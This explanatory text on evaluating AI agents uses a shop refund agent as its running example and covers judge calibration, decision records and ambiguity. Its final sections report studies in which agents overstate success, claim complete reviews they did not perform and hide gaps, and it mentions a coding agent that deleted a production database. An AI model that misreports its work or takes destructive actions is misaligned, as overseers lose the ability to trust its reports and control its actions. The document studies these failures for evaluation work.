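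- **A judge model**, stronger than the agent, read the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt demanded evidence and warned that decorative additions can reduce sign-ups.
- **An outside check** ran simulated visitors through the new page and kept the edit only if sign-ups rose.

The agent had no access to the simulator. Park and Choi used each check in three runs of six edits, and the harness undid every edit the check rejected. They then repeated the experiment with a task whose success was visible in the page itself. The page had to contain a form, an email field and a submit button, with exactly three sign-up steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The table shows the share of accepted edits that brought no improvement.

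| Check | Sign-ups, measured outside the page | Requirements visible in the page |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Judge model | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Outside check | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the first task, the judge could count the words and measure the page, but nothing in the files showed how visitors would respond. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23. It also rejected three of the eight real improvements. On the second task, the judge could compare the page with the requirements, so its false acceptances disappeared. Self-evaluation hardly improved because it never made that comparison. The agent described every edit on the first task as an improvement. On both tasks the self-evaluation rule accepted whatever the agent proposed, so its error rate was the share of those proposals that were useless or harmful.

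The judge's 0.44 comes from a very small sample of nine accepted edits, four of them bad, all by a single agent model. The outside check scores 0.00 by definition, since it accepts only what the simulator counts as an improvement. Park and Choi changed their definition of a false acceptance after drafting the plan. The draft counted only edits with exactly zero effect. Under that definition, all three checks score 0.00 on the first task, because the bad edits they accepted did harm. On the second task, the useless edits mostly changed nothing, so the two columns reflect somewhat different errors.

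The simulator can be wrong too. It rewarded removing an email verification step, a change the judge had rejected because it would inflate the count with unverified sign-ups. Many site owners would also reject that change.

The explanation is more convincing than the exact rates, and it applies directly to the shop. A judge can assess whether "your refund is on its way" sounds polite, but it needs the payment record to check whether the statement is true.

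### Calibrating a judge against human labels

To calibrate a judge, people grade a sample of runs without knowing its verdicts, and the team compares the two sets of grades. Suppose 800 of 1,000 runs are good and 200 are bad, and the judge passes 95 percent of the good runs and 30 percent of the bad ones:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 760 | 40 | 800 |
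| Bad runs | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Of the 820 runs that the judge accepts, 60 (7.3 percent) are bad. The judge's pass rate of 82 percent is close to the true 80 percent only because the 60 bad runs it accepts nearly offset the 40 good runs it rejects. If half the runs were bad, the judge would still pass 62.5 percent at the same error rates.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula from 1978. Let *q*₁ be the share of good runs that the judge passes, *q*₀ the share of bad runs that it rejects, and θ the true pass rate. The judge's pass rate *p* consists of good runs it rightly passes and bad runs it wrongly passes. Solving for θ gives the correction:

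```
p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)
  = (0.82 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1)
  = 0.52 / 0.65 = 0.80
```

The formula recovers the rate for the whole set, but it can't identify the 60 bad runs.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the team only has estimates of *q*₀ and *q*₁. If people label 100 good and 100 bad runs for calibration, the 95 percent interval around the corrected 80 percent is about 7 points either way. If they instead grade 200 randomly chosen runs and ignore the judge, the interval is about 5.5 points either way. In this example, using the judge makes the estimate less precise for the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a well-known set of chatbot comparisons and found that none gave a more precise estimate than human grading alone for the same number of labels, though one did on an easier benchmark.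 The shop may still want the judge, because it can screen every run and the shop can reuse the calibration for several months.

The correction fails mainly when the judge is weak or its error rates change. If a judge passes 60 percent of good runs and 50 percent of bad ones, the denominator is 0.1, so a 2-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes a 20-point error in the result. Error rates can change when the shop updates its agent. Suppose the new version describes its failures more persuasively, so the judge now passes 60 percent of bad runs. The true success rate is still 80 percent, but the judge passes 88 percent of all runs, and the correction with the old error rates gives 89 percent.

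In real data on biology questions, Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the same judge was much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for another. When Fiedler used one calibration for both models, the corrected comparison confidently favoured the worse model. A team comparing two agents should therefore calibrate the judge on each, and again after any substantial change to the agent or the judge.

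### Measuring agreement

Researchers often report how frequently a judge agrees with people. In the example this is 900 of 1,000 runs, or 90 percent. That sounds good until one considers a judge that passes everything, which would reach 80 percent without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

```
kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

chance = 0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.692
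kappa  = (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.68
```

The chance term is the agreement expected if the judge and the person kept their own pass rates but gave verdicts independently. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the judge that passes everything gets, means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa also depends on how common bad runs are. If only 5 percent of runs were bad, the same error rates would give a kappa of 0.50. Reporting *q*₀ and *q*₁ alongside kappa is more informative.

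Caban explains that Cohen's kappa fits only when the same two raters grade every item into categories. Fleiss' kappa is the usual choice for three or more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered scales and missing ratings. For scores that decide whether a system goes into use, Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80, which the shop's judge would not meet.

Caban's August 2026 review covers 55 papers related to agent evaluation, of which 26 (47 percent) report no chance-corrected agreement statistic and another five report only raw agreement. Caban selected the papers partly to illustrate different failures, so 47 percent isn't an estimate for the whole field. Some of the 26 also grade agents with a fixed program, as τ-bench does by comparing databases. Rater agreement doesn't apply to such a program, and what needs checking is whether its rule is right. Caban's broader finding,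 that about 80 percent of the papers misuse or omit these statistics, is less secure because four raters, three of them language models, put that share anywhere from 61 to 84 percent.

When papers report how well a judge agrees with humans on agent runs, the agreement can be high. The judge in *SkillForgeBench* (2026) matched a human on 96 percent of decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. *ClawTrack* (2026) graded individual turns with a rubric that described each score level. Its judge's kappa with human graders was 0.85, close to the 0.87 among the humans. Both papers used detailed rubrics written for their own tasks, so another team can't assume its judge will reach the same figures.

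### Sending cases to people

A team can use the judge to decide which cases people should review. People should review some cases whatever the verdict, such as refunds above the approval limit. They should also review cases that the judge rejects, marks "cannot assess", or judges differently when the order of the evidence changes.

Disagreement within a panel of judges is another signal. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three judge models with three financial analysts on 4,052 decisions about research reports. When both groups were unanimous, they agreed with each other in 98.7 percent of cases. That figure excludes decisions on which the analysts disagreed, so it overstates how far a team can trust unanimous judges. Taking several verdicts from one model helps less. Mohammadi took three verdicts per run, and the majority vote missed the invented promise in 42 runs. In 32 of those, all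 three verdicts missed it.

For the remaining cases, the shop can compare the expected loss with the cost of a review. Suppose 5 percent of its 10,000 monthly refunds are bad and the judge has the error rates from the example. The judge rejects 825 refunds, of which 350 are bad, and passes 9,175, of which 150 are bad. If a bad refund costs the shop 40 euros, reviewing a rejected one saves about 17 euros on average, while reviewing a passed one saves about 65 cents. At five minutes per review, it makes sense to check all the rejected refunds, which takes about 69 hours a month, but not all the passed ones. The shop should still review a random sample of passed refunds, because otherwise it wouldn't know how many bad ones the judge misses or notice when the judge gets worse.

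A poor judge can flag more runs than people can review. With the error rates of Mohammadi's reply-only judge, the shop would get about 3,400 flags a month, and only 9 percent would be for bad runs. Reviewers would need nearly 290 hours to check them all. People doing this for hours are likely to get tired and start approving cases by habit. The shop can limit the length of review shifts and mix in a few runs with known faults to measure how many the reviewers miss.

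Even experts disagree on open questions. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), people with graduate-level training chose the better of two AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed only 58 percent of the time, while the judge agreed with an individual expert 68 percent of the time. The study used just ten pairs of reports, so that difference could easily be chance. Still, the experts' disagreement suggests that the human labels used for calibration may contain errors, and the correction formula treats those labels as the truth. For a task like the March report, several people should grade each calibration case and settle their differences before anyone compares the judge's grades with theirs.

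Reviewers also need evidence beyond the agent's reply. Like a judge, a person who reads only "your refund is on its way" can't tell whether the refund exists, so the review screen should show the payment record next to the reply.

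## Recording how the agent read its instructions and why it acted

Suppose the customer attaches a photo to the lamp request. The photo shows a brass lamp with a cracked shade. Order 7312 lists a brass lamp at 40 euros and a ceramic one at 65 euros. One agent compares the photo with the order and refunds the brass lamp. Another ignores the photo and refunds the first lamp on the list, which is also the brass one. Both make the same tool calls with the same arguments, and both runs satisfy every postcondition. The recorded prompts are also identical, because both models received the photo.

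The shop can't tell from a log of actions which of the two agents it has, and the difference matters for later customers. If 200 customers a month each want a refund for one of two lamps, and either lamp is equally likely to be the broken one, the guessing agent will refund the wrong lamp about 100 times a month.

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give a similar example from Oracle, where an agent investigates database failures. In two runs, the agent makes the same tool calls to check whether the program that accepts database connections is working. In one run it does this because it is going through the infrastructure layer by layer, and in the other because it has recognised a code in the error message.

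Vispute and Kadam argue that extracting the agent's reason from the model's text afterwards is unreliable because the model may not have written a reason, may have invented one after the fact, or may phrase the same reason differently in every run. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but Wang and colleagues similarly count reasoning as recorded in their survey of agent logging only if the log contains an explicit plan or rationale, not just prompts, responses and actions.

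### What a decision record contains

A decision record is a structured log entry for one consequential action. It has nine fields, and the harness can fill in five of them without relying on the model:

| Field | What it contains | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs seen | The messages, tool results and documents in the prompt when the model chose | Harness |
| Instruction as understood | The request with every vague reference resolved | Model |
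| Readings rejected | Other plausible meanings, with the evidence against each | Model |
| Assumptions | What the agent took to be true without evidence | Model |
| Policy applied | The rules, their version and the result of each check | Harness |
| Identity and authority | Which agent acted, for whom, and within what limits | Harness |
| Stated reason | The model's explanation of its choice | Model |
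| Action | The exact call that the harness carried out | Harness |
| Resulting state | What changed, according to the system that holds the data | Harness |

The second, third and fourth fields form the interpretation entry. They distinguish the two lamp agents, provided the model fills them in truthfully, which is a separate problem.

The record should contain the inputs that actually entered the prompt. Vispute and Kadam record the specific passages that the agent retrieved, because a list of the databases it could have searched doesn't show what it read. The record should also show where the instruction came from. In the design in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the software that approves an action receives the instruction's source, which is either the person the agent works for or content the agent retrieved. If a customer's photo contained the words "refund both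 lamps", an auditor would need to know that the instruction came from the photo.

Each argument of the call needs a source too. *PolicyGuide* (2026) requires a note of where every value came from before an agent may change any data. A customer's claim that the lamp cost 65 euros isn't an acceptable source for the amount, because the order database holds the price.

### A record for the lamp refund

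For the agent that used the photo, the whole record might be:

```
{
  "operation_id": "7312-item-1",
  "span": "s7",
  "inputs": ["message-1", "photo-1", "order-7312", "refund-policy"],
  "interpretation": {
    "instruction": "please refund the broken lamp from my last order",
    "given_by": "customer C-204",
    "understood_as": "refund item 1 of order 7312 in full",
    "basis": "photo_match",
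    "rejected": [
      {"reading": "refund item 2",
       "because": "item 2 is ceramic, the photo shows brass"},
      {"reading": "refund both lamps",
       "because": "the message mentions one lamp"}
    ],
    "assumptions": ["the photo shows the lamp from this order"]
  },
  "policy": {
    "version": "2026-11",
    "checks": {"days_since_delivery": 12, "limit_days": 30,
               "approval_needed": false, "earlier_refund": false}
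  },
  "authority": {
    "agent": "refund-desk", "model": "desk-model",
    "delegated_by": "support team",
    "limit": "50 euros per item without approval"
  },
  "stated_reason": "The photo matches the brass lamp, item 1.",
  "action": {
    "tool": "issue_refund", "call_id": "call-3",
    "arguments": {"order": 7312, "item": 1, "amount": 40},
    "sources": {"order": "order lookup", "item": "photo-1",
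                "amount": "order lookup"}
  },
  "result": {"refund": "R-5510", "status": "accepted",
             "read_from": "payment service"}
}
```

The operation ID is the same label the harness sends to the payment service to prevent a second refund, so anyone can match the record with the payment. The auditor in the earlier example can use the policy version and the limit to see which approval limit applied in February.

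For the guessing agent, an accurate interpretation entry would have the basis "assumption", no rejected readings, and the assumption "item 1 is the broken lamp". The harness can block any refund whose basis is "assumption" and ask the customer instead.

### Published designs

Vispute and Kadam call their design the Agent Execution Record. One file, the envelope, holds the facts known at the start: what triggered the run, which model and prompt version the agent used, what it retrieved, and who gave it authority. In their example, a ticket about failed database connections triggers the run, the payments team delegates the work, and the agent may only read monitoring data.

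Each step has three written fields besides the tool call. The intent is why the agent chose the step, the observation is what it concluded from the result, and the inference is how that conclusion changes its strategy. In step 2 of the example, the intent is to find the failing machine, and the tool reports that machine 3 isn't accepting connections. The observation is that this explains the customers' errors, and the inference is that the underlying cause is still unknown, so the agent needs a new plan.

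Plans have version numbers, and the second plan records step 2 as the reason for the change. At the end, the agent gives a verdict (machine 3 ran out of memory) and lists the steps that support it. Step 1 isn't among them, because it only ruled out another cause. The verdict also lists each rejected hypothesis with the step that counted against it.

Because every run has the same fields, a team can query thousands of runs at once, for example to find how often the agent changes its plan after the first step. The team can also give the recorded tool results to a new model and compare its conclusions with the old ones. But Vispute and Kadam haven't yet published results showing that any of this improves an agent. They give storage figures of 25 to 130 KB per investigation, compared with about 560 KB for saving the agent's full state at every step, but these come from a stylised ten-step example.

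The Decision Event Schema comes from work on automated risk decisions. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, applies it to agents. It describes a single decision with seven properties. Compared with the nine fields above, the two designs cover the following:

| Field | Agent Execution Record (published example) | Decision Event Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs seen | Retrieved context, tool results | Inputs |
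| Instruction as understood | No field of its own | No property of its own |
| Readings rejected | Only for hypotheses about the cause | No property of its own |
| Assumptions | No field of its own | No property of its own |
| Policy applied | No field of its own | Policy basis |
| Identity and authority | Authority chain, permissions | Operator identity, authorization envelope |
| Stated reason | Intent and inference | Reasoning trace |
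| Action | Tool calls | Output action |
| Resulting state | Tool results, observation | Post-condition state |

Neither design has a dedicated place to record how the agent understood its instruction. The closest entry in the Agent Execution Record is the rationale for the first plan, but a model could write "refund the broken lamp" there without specifying which lamp. A team that adopts either design should probably add an entry for the agent's interpretation.

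### Rebuilding decisions from ordinary traces

A team could instead try to reconstruct decisions from the traces it already has. In May 2026, Solozobov tested how well this works on sample traces for six vendor systems: Amazon's Bedrock Agents, the tracing product LangSmith, Anthropic's tool use, OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's Vertex Agent Engine with OpenTelemetry, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

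A program sorted the fragments of each trace by time, grouped them into decisions and tried to fill in the seven properties. In the table, "yes" means that the trace contained complete evidence, "partly" means that the evidence was split or incomplete, and "no" means that the trace contained no evidence of the required kind. "Hidden" means that the evidence exists in principle but outsiders can't inspect it.

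| Property | Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | Vertex | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Policy basis | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Operator identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Authorization envelope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Output action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
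| Post-condition state | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Completeness | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The program could recover the action in all six systems, the governing policy in three and the model's reasoning in none. The completeness score counts "yes" as 1 and "partly" as ½, then divides the total by the seven properties. Bedrock has six complete properties, so it scores 6/7, or 85.7 percent. Vertex and MCP both score 3/7, or 42.9 percent. The Vertex trace identifies the operator but lacks the limits of the agent's authority, while the MCP trace includes those limits but doesn't identify the operator. A reconstruction from public reports of the Replit incident, in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database, also scored 42.9 percent.

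These figures are a weak basis for choosing a vendor. Each system had only one trace, a hand-made example with placeholder data that came with Solozobov's own software. One person, who also designed the schema, did the classification. The Bedrock example got its "yes" for policy only because it includes a step that names "refund-policy-v3", so part of the variation reflects what the examples happened to contain. Solozobov doesn't rank the vendors and notes that real traces could score higher or lower.

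The reasoning row seems more reliable than the rest because all six systems got the same result. However, Solozobov defines reasoning strictly, as the deliberation that led to the action, so a vendor's log of routing and tool selection doesn't count even if the vendor labels it as reasoning. The harness could fill some of this gap by asking the model for its reason at the time of the action, though the answer would still be the model's own account. The shop could run a similar check on its own traces by trying to fill in the nine fields for ten real refunds.

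### When to write the record, and in what form

The agent should state its interpretation of the instructions and its reason for acting before it acts, because once the model has seen the result, it can fit its explanation to it. An early record also lets the harness stop an action that rests on a guess. Since the result isn't known yet, the harness has to open the entry before the call and complete it afterwards. If the harness crashes in between, the shop can see from the open entry that it needs to check whether a refund exists.

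If the log is unavailable, AgentTrace, the logging package described earlier, lets the agent continue. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines the opposite approach, "fail-closed", in which a missing record blocks the action. The records come from a service that checks each tool call against the organisation's rules and then allows it, denies it or requires human approval. Each record contains the input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an operation ID. Failing closed is probably right for refunds, since a delayed refund is easier to fix than one that nobody can explain, but a search for opening hours doesn't need the same protection.

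Free text is the easiest to produce and the hardest to analyse. Vispute and Kadam compare it to storing addresses as notes instead of in columns for street and city. With a fixed field for the basis of each choice, the shop can count how many of last month's refunds rested on an assumption. But a fixed list can't anticipate every reason, and requiring a field encourages filler. Vispute and Kadam warn of annotations that sound plausible but contain no information. A reasonable compromise is a short list of codes for the basis and one sentence of free text for the reason, with "none" allowed in the field for rejected readings.

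The simplest way to collect the model's part is to add it to the schema of the refund tool:

```
"understood_as": {"type": "string"},
"basis": {"type": "string",
          "enum": ["customer_named_item", "photo_match",
                   "only_matching_item", "assumption"]},
"item":  {"type": "string", "enum": ["1", "2", "unclear"]}
```

If the provider keeps this order, the model writes its interpretation before it picks the item. In the example trace, the model took 3.6 seconds to write 210 tokens, so 150 tokens of extra text would add about 2.6 seconds.

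That delay is one reason not to require a full record at every step. The Agent Execution Record annotates every step, which suits an investigation where the path matters as much as the result. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) instead uses an append-only log with exactly one entry for each decision about whether to change the system's shared state. The entry for a refusal includes the rule that the proposed change would have broken.

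On the platform with 100,000 runs a day and 40 spans per run, a 2 KB record for every span would take 8 GB a day. If one run in twenty issues a refund, recording only the refunds would take 10 MB a day. But recording only refunds can miss an earlier mistake that led to a wrong refund. For example, the agent might take "my last order" to mean the last order delivered when the customer meant the last one placed. The refund's interpretation entry should therefore cover every reference in the request, including those the agent resolved several steps earlier.

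The harness, rather than the model, should determine which steps are consequential. It can use the amount of money involved, whether the action is reversible, and whether data leaves the company. Experiments suggest that models give these factors little weight.

### Whether agents notice that a request is unclear

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on server administration tasks, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. They wrote 69 tasks in 32 versions each, varying how clearly the instruction described the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The right action was the same in every version of a task, and a program compared the state before and after each run.

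Across five combinations of model and harness, between 55.8 and 67.8 percent of the runs in which the agent acted changed the wrong object or did more than necessary. How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When the agent acted, 67.9 percent of runs with an exact target were fully correct, compared with only 8.6 percent of runs with the vaguest target, 75.1 percent of which changed a wrong object. The agents generally picked something plausible from what they could see, like the agent that refunds the first lamp.

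Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have affected shared or production systems (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5 percent). The models were fairly small and ran with all confirmation prompts switched off, so these rates don't predict accidents in a supervised system.

Models often recognise ambiguity without acting on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When the prompt contained only the question, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5 percent of ambiguous cases. Models asked even less often when they were also given relevant documents. These results may not apply to current agents, because the newest models in the study are from early 2025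 and answering a question is less risky than taking an action such as issuing a refund.

The result suggests a safeguard that adds only one model call before each consequential action, to check whether the request has more than one reading. But most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so the shop would first have to measure how often the check raises false alarms.

Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, also tend not to notice when a request is missing details. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as the time period or the exact technical term from research questions. The table shows how three agents responded on one benchmark when all such details were missing.

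| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The answers' quality scores fell by 60 to 65 percent on that benchmark. On the two benchmarks where the researchers checked citations, the cited sources supported the claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked only the citations would have found little wrong. In one case, the original question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs.

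In three of four conditions, runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than runs that showed no awareness of a gap. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, and any guess is then likely to fail.

Models also differ in what they disclose. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observed 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. Most of the larger GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models often filled gaps silently. An instruction in the prompt may not change this. When the researchers told two Gemma models to adopt the behaviour they showed least often, the instruction worked almost perfectly for decorative symbols. For the handling of missing information, the requested behaviour rose from 1.6 to 11.6 percent of runs in the larger model and stayed at 1.6 percent in the smaller one.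 A required field that the harness checks is therefore probably more reliable than a sentence in the prompt, although the harness can only check that the field isn't empty.

### Whether asking helps

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortened the descriptions of 500 programming problems so that important details were missing. A second model, which had the full description, played the user. Without explicit encouragement, the agents mostly didn't ask it questions. When the prompt required them to ask, every model solved significantly more problems than it did from the short description alone, with gains of up to 74 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full information, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 percent of its own.

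These gains may be slightly too high, because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which the full description doesn't necessarily reveal. The agents asked for that information in 9 to 31 percent of cases, depending on the model. A real customer might also not know the answer. When the prompt left the choice to the agent, only Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.5 were good at telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, with accuracies of 89 and 84 percent.

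How much a question can help depends on what is missing from the agent's instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the goal, the context or the constraints from 48 tasks and tested five models in four harnesses, in 20,160 runs. Context means details such as which file or data source to use, and constraints are limits on what the agent may do. A run succeeded if it completed the task and respected all the original constraints, including those the agent hadn't been given. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so for the last column the researchers estimated the effect of an answer by replacing each run that contained a question with the results for the complete task.

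| Missing from the request | Task completed | Constraints respected | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A missing goal usually stops the work, so somebody notices. When constraints were missing, the agents completed as many tasks as ever, but no run was acceptable. The runs were graded on rules the agents never received, as a company's auditors would grade them. The agents rarely asked about constraints, so answering their questions would hardly have helped. If the shop leaves its approval limit out of the agent's instructions, it can't count on the agent to ask whether there is one, so the limit has to be in the harness.

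The harness also affects how often agents ask questions. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents running in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete requests, against 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. Ji and colleagues found that the same OpenAI model asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5 percent in another. They suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking an explicit option, but they didn't test this. Giving the agent a tool for asking questions takes little work, so it seems worth trying.

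### When to ask and when to log an assumption

*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, warns that asking too many questions wastes the user's time and can fill the prompt with irrelevant answers. It also considers whether users can answer the questions. For example, a customer can say which lamp broke but probably doesn't know which refund code the payment service expects.

Before asking the user, the agent should check whether the answer is already on record. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, divides missing details into stable habits, which an agent can infer from the user's history, and current circumstances, which only the user can supply. In the shop example, the agent can look up which card paid for the order, but without a photo it has to ask which lamp is broken.

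An agent can look things up when it should ask the user. *PolicyGuide* instructs an agent to search the records when an identifier is missing, instead of asking for it, and to handle every record that matches the description. This works for "cancel all my orders from May". But if a customer with two lamps asks for a refund for "the broken lamp", an agent that follows the instruction literally could refund both, because both match "lamp" and the database doesn't record which one is broken.

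*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) bases the choice on how much a question would reduce uncertainty, which information theory measures in bits. If both lamps are equally likely to be the broken one, asking which it is removes one bit of uncertainty. If a photo makes one lamp 95 percent likely, asking removes only 0.29 bits. Asking about the payment card adds nothing, since the agent can look it up.

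Bits don't reflect the cost of a mistake, however, and a wrong refund of 400 euros matters more than one of 4 euros. A simple rule includes the cost:

```
ask if  p × L > c

p = chance that the agent's reading is wrong
L = loss if it acts on a wrong reading
c = cost of asking
```

Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop 40 euros and a question costs 1 euro in delay and annoyance. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of error is above 2.5 percent. Guessing between two lamps has an expected loss of 20 euros, so the agent should ask.

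Estimating *p* is the difficult part, and a model's own confidence may be a poor guide. Decision records are a better source. If the shop has 300 refunds with the basis "photo_match" and 6 turned out to be wrong, *p* is about 2 percent and the expected loss is 80 cents. The agent can act on a photo without asking and log the assumption that the photo shows the lamp from this order. With only six errors, the estimate is rough and the true rate could easily be above 2.5 percent, so the shop should keep counting errors.

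The agent should also tell the customer how it read the request, for instance "I have refunded the brass lamp, 40 euros". A customer whose ceramic lamp broke can then object the same day. If the agent records its assumption only in the log, nobody may read it until a customer complains.

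## Checking what the agent says about its own work

The model writes both its messages to the customer, such as "I have refunded the brass lamp, 40 euros", and the stated reasons in its decision records, so either can be false. A program can check a claim of completion against the records of what happened. A stated reason is harder to check because no log shows what caused the model's choice.

### How often completion claims are wrong

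Advani's false success reports came from sessions with simulated customers, but real users get them too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 agents' reports on their work. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The paper found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37 percent) and three or more in 57. It calls a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't establish it, so an unfaithful claim can still be true.

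To see what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues also collected claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. They classified 339 of them, counting some in more than one category:

| Problem | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after the agent had pushed a change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A count of 14 pending to-do files in a directory that held ten |
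| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A program supposedly prints no closing message in trial mode, though it does |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", from a health check of the previous version |

The percentages cover only errors that users noticed, and the mix of uncaught errors may be different. In many cases, the agent making the claim had done real work. In the first example, the agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before pushing the result to the wrong place.

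In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured false claims under controlled conditions. They gave twelve models five tasks that required reading a set of files, such as auditing the code of a billing service. The files always fitted into the model's context window, and a file counted as covered if the model received even one line unique to it. Even so, only 366 of 1,140 runs (32 percent) covered every file. For the other 774, a judge model compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had missed.

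| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs: gap admitted | Incomplete runs: gap not mentioned | Incomplete runs: full review claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
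| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the tasks and had 40. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed to have reviewed everything, but its report usually didn't mention that the review was incomplete, which misleads the reader almost as much.

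The researchers had also planted defects in the files. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a full review, it missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent in runs where it covered every file. When the agent admitted a gap, it missed 77 percent, but readers knew that the review was incomplete. In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, requiring the agent to split the work among sub-agents raised the share of complete reviews, but 83 to 100 percent of the incomplete reviews still didn't disclose the gap.

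These rates apply to demanding tasks. Simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and the researchers refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Several of the models now have newer versions.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, because graders often can't tell whether the work actually succeeded. They didn't test this, but they note that OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by its o3 model and then trained models to admit when a task was impossible. Reports from the three GPT-5.6 models, which came later, still misled the reader in 94 percent of incomplete runs.

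### False confirmations and missing admissions

An agent can also make a false claim because a website gave it a false confirmation. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran browser agents on seven self-hosted websites, with and without a deliberate fault. The agents used Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash. In 504 of the 3,114 runs with a fault, the site returned a success response but changed nothing on the server. The agents failed in 70 percent of those 504 runs, with failure rates from 62 to 94 percent depending on the model.

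In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to a shop, received the forged response and finished at step 5 without checking the order's status. It completed the same return on the unchanged site. The six agents also failed about 44 percent of all tasks on the unchanged sites, so the forgery did not cause every failure. But an agent could have noticed the problem by reading the order again, because the researchers only used faults that were visible somewhere on the site.

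Across all kinds of fault, 54 to 85 percent of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. An agent can declare a run finished without saying that it succeeded, so this is not quite a rate of false success claims.

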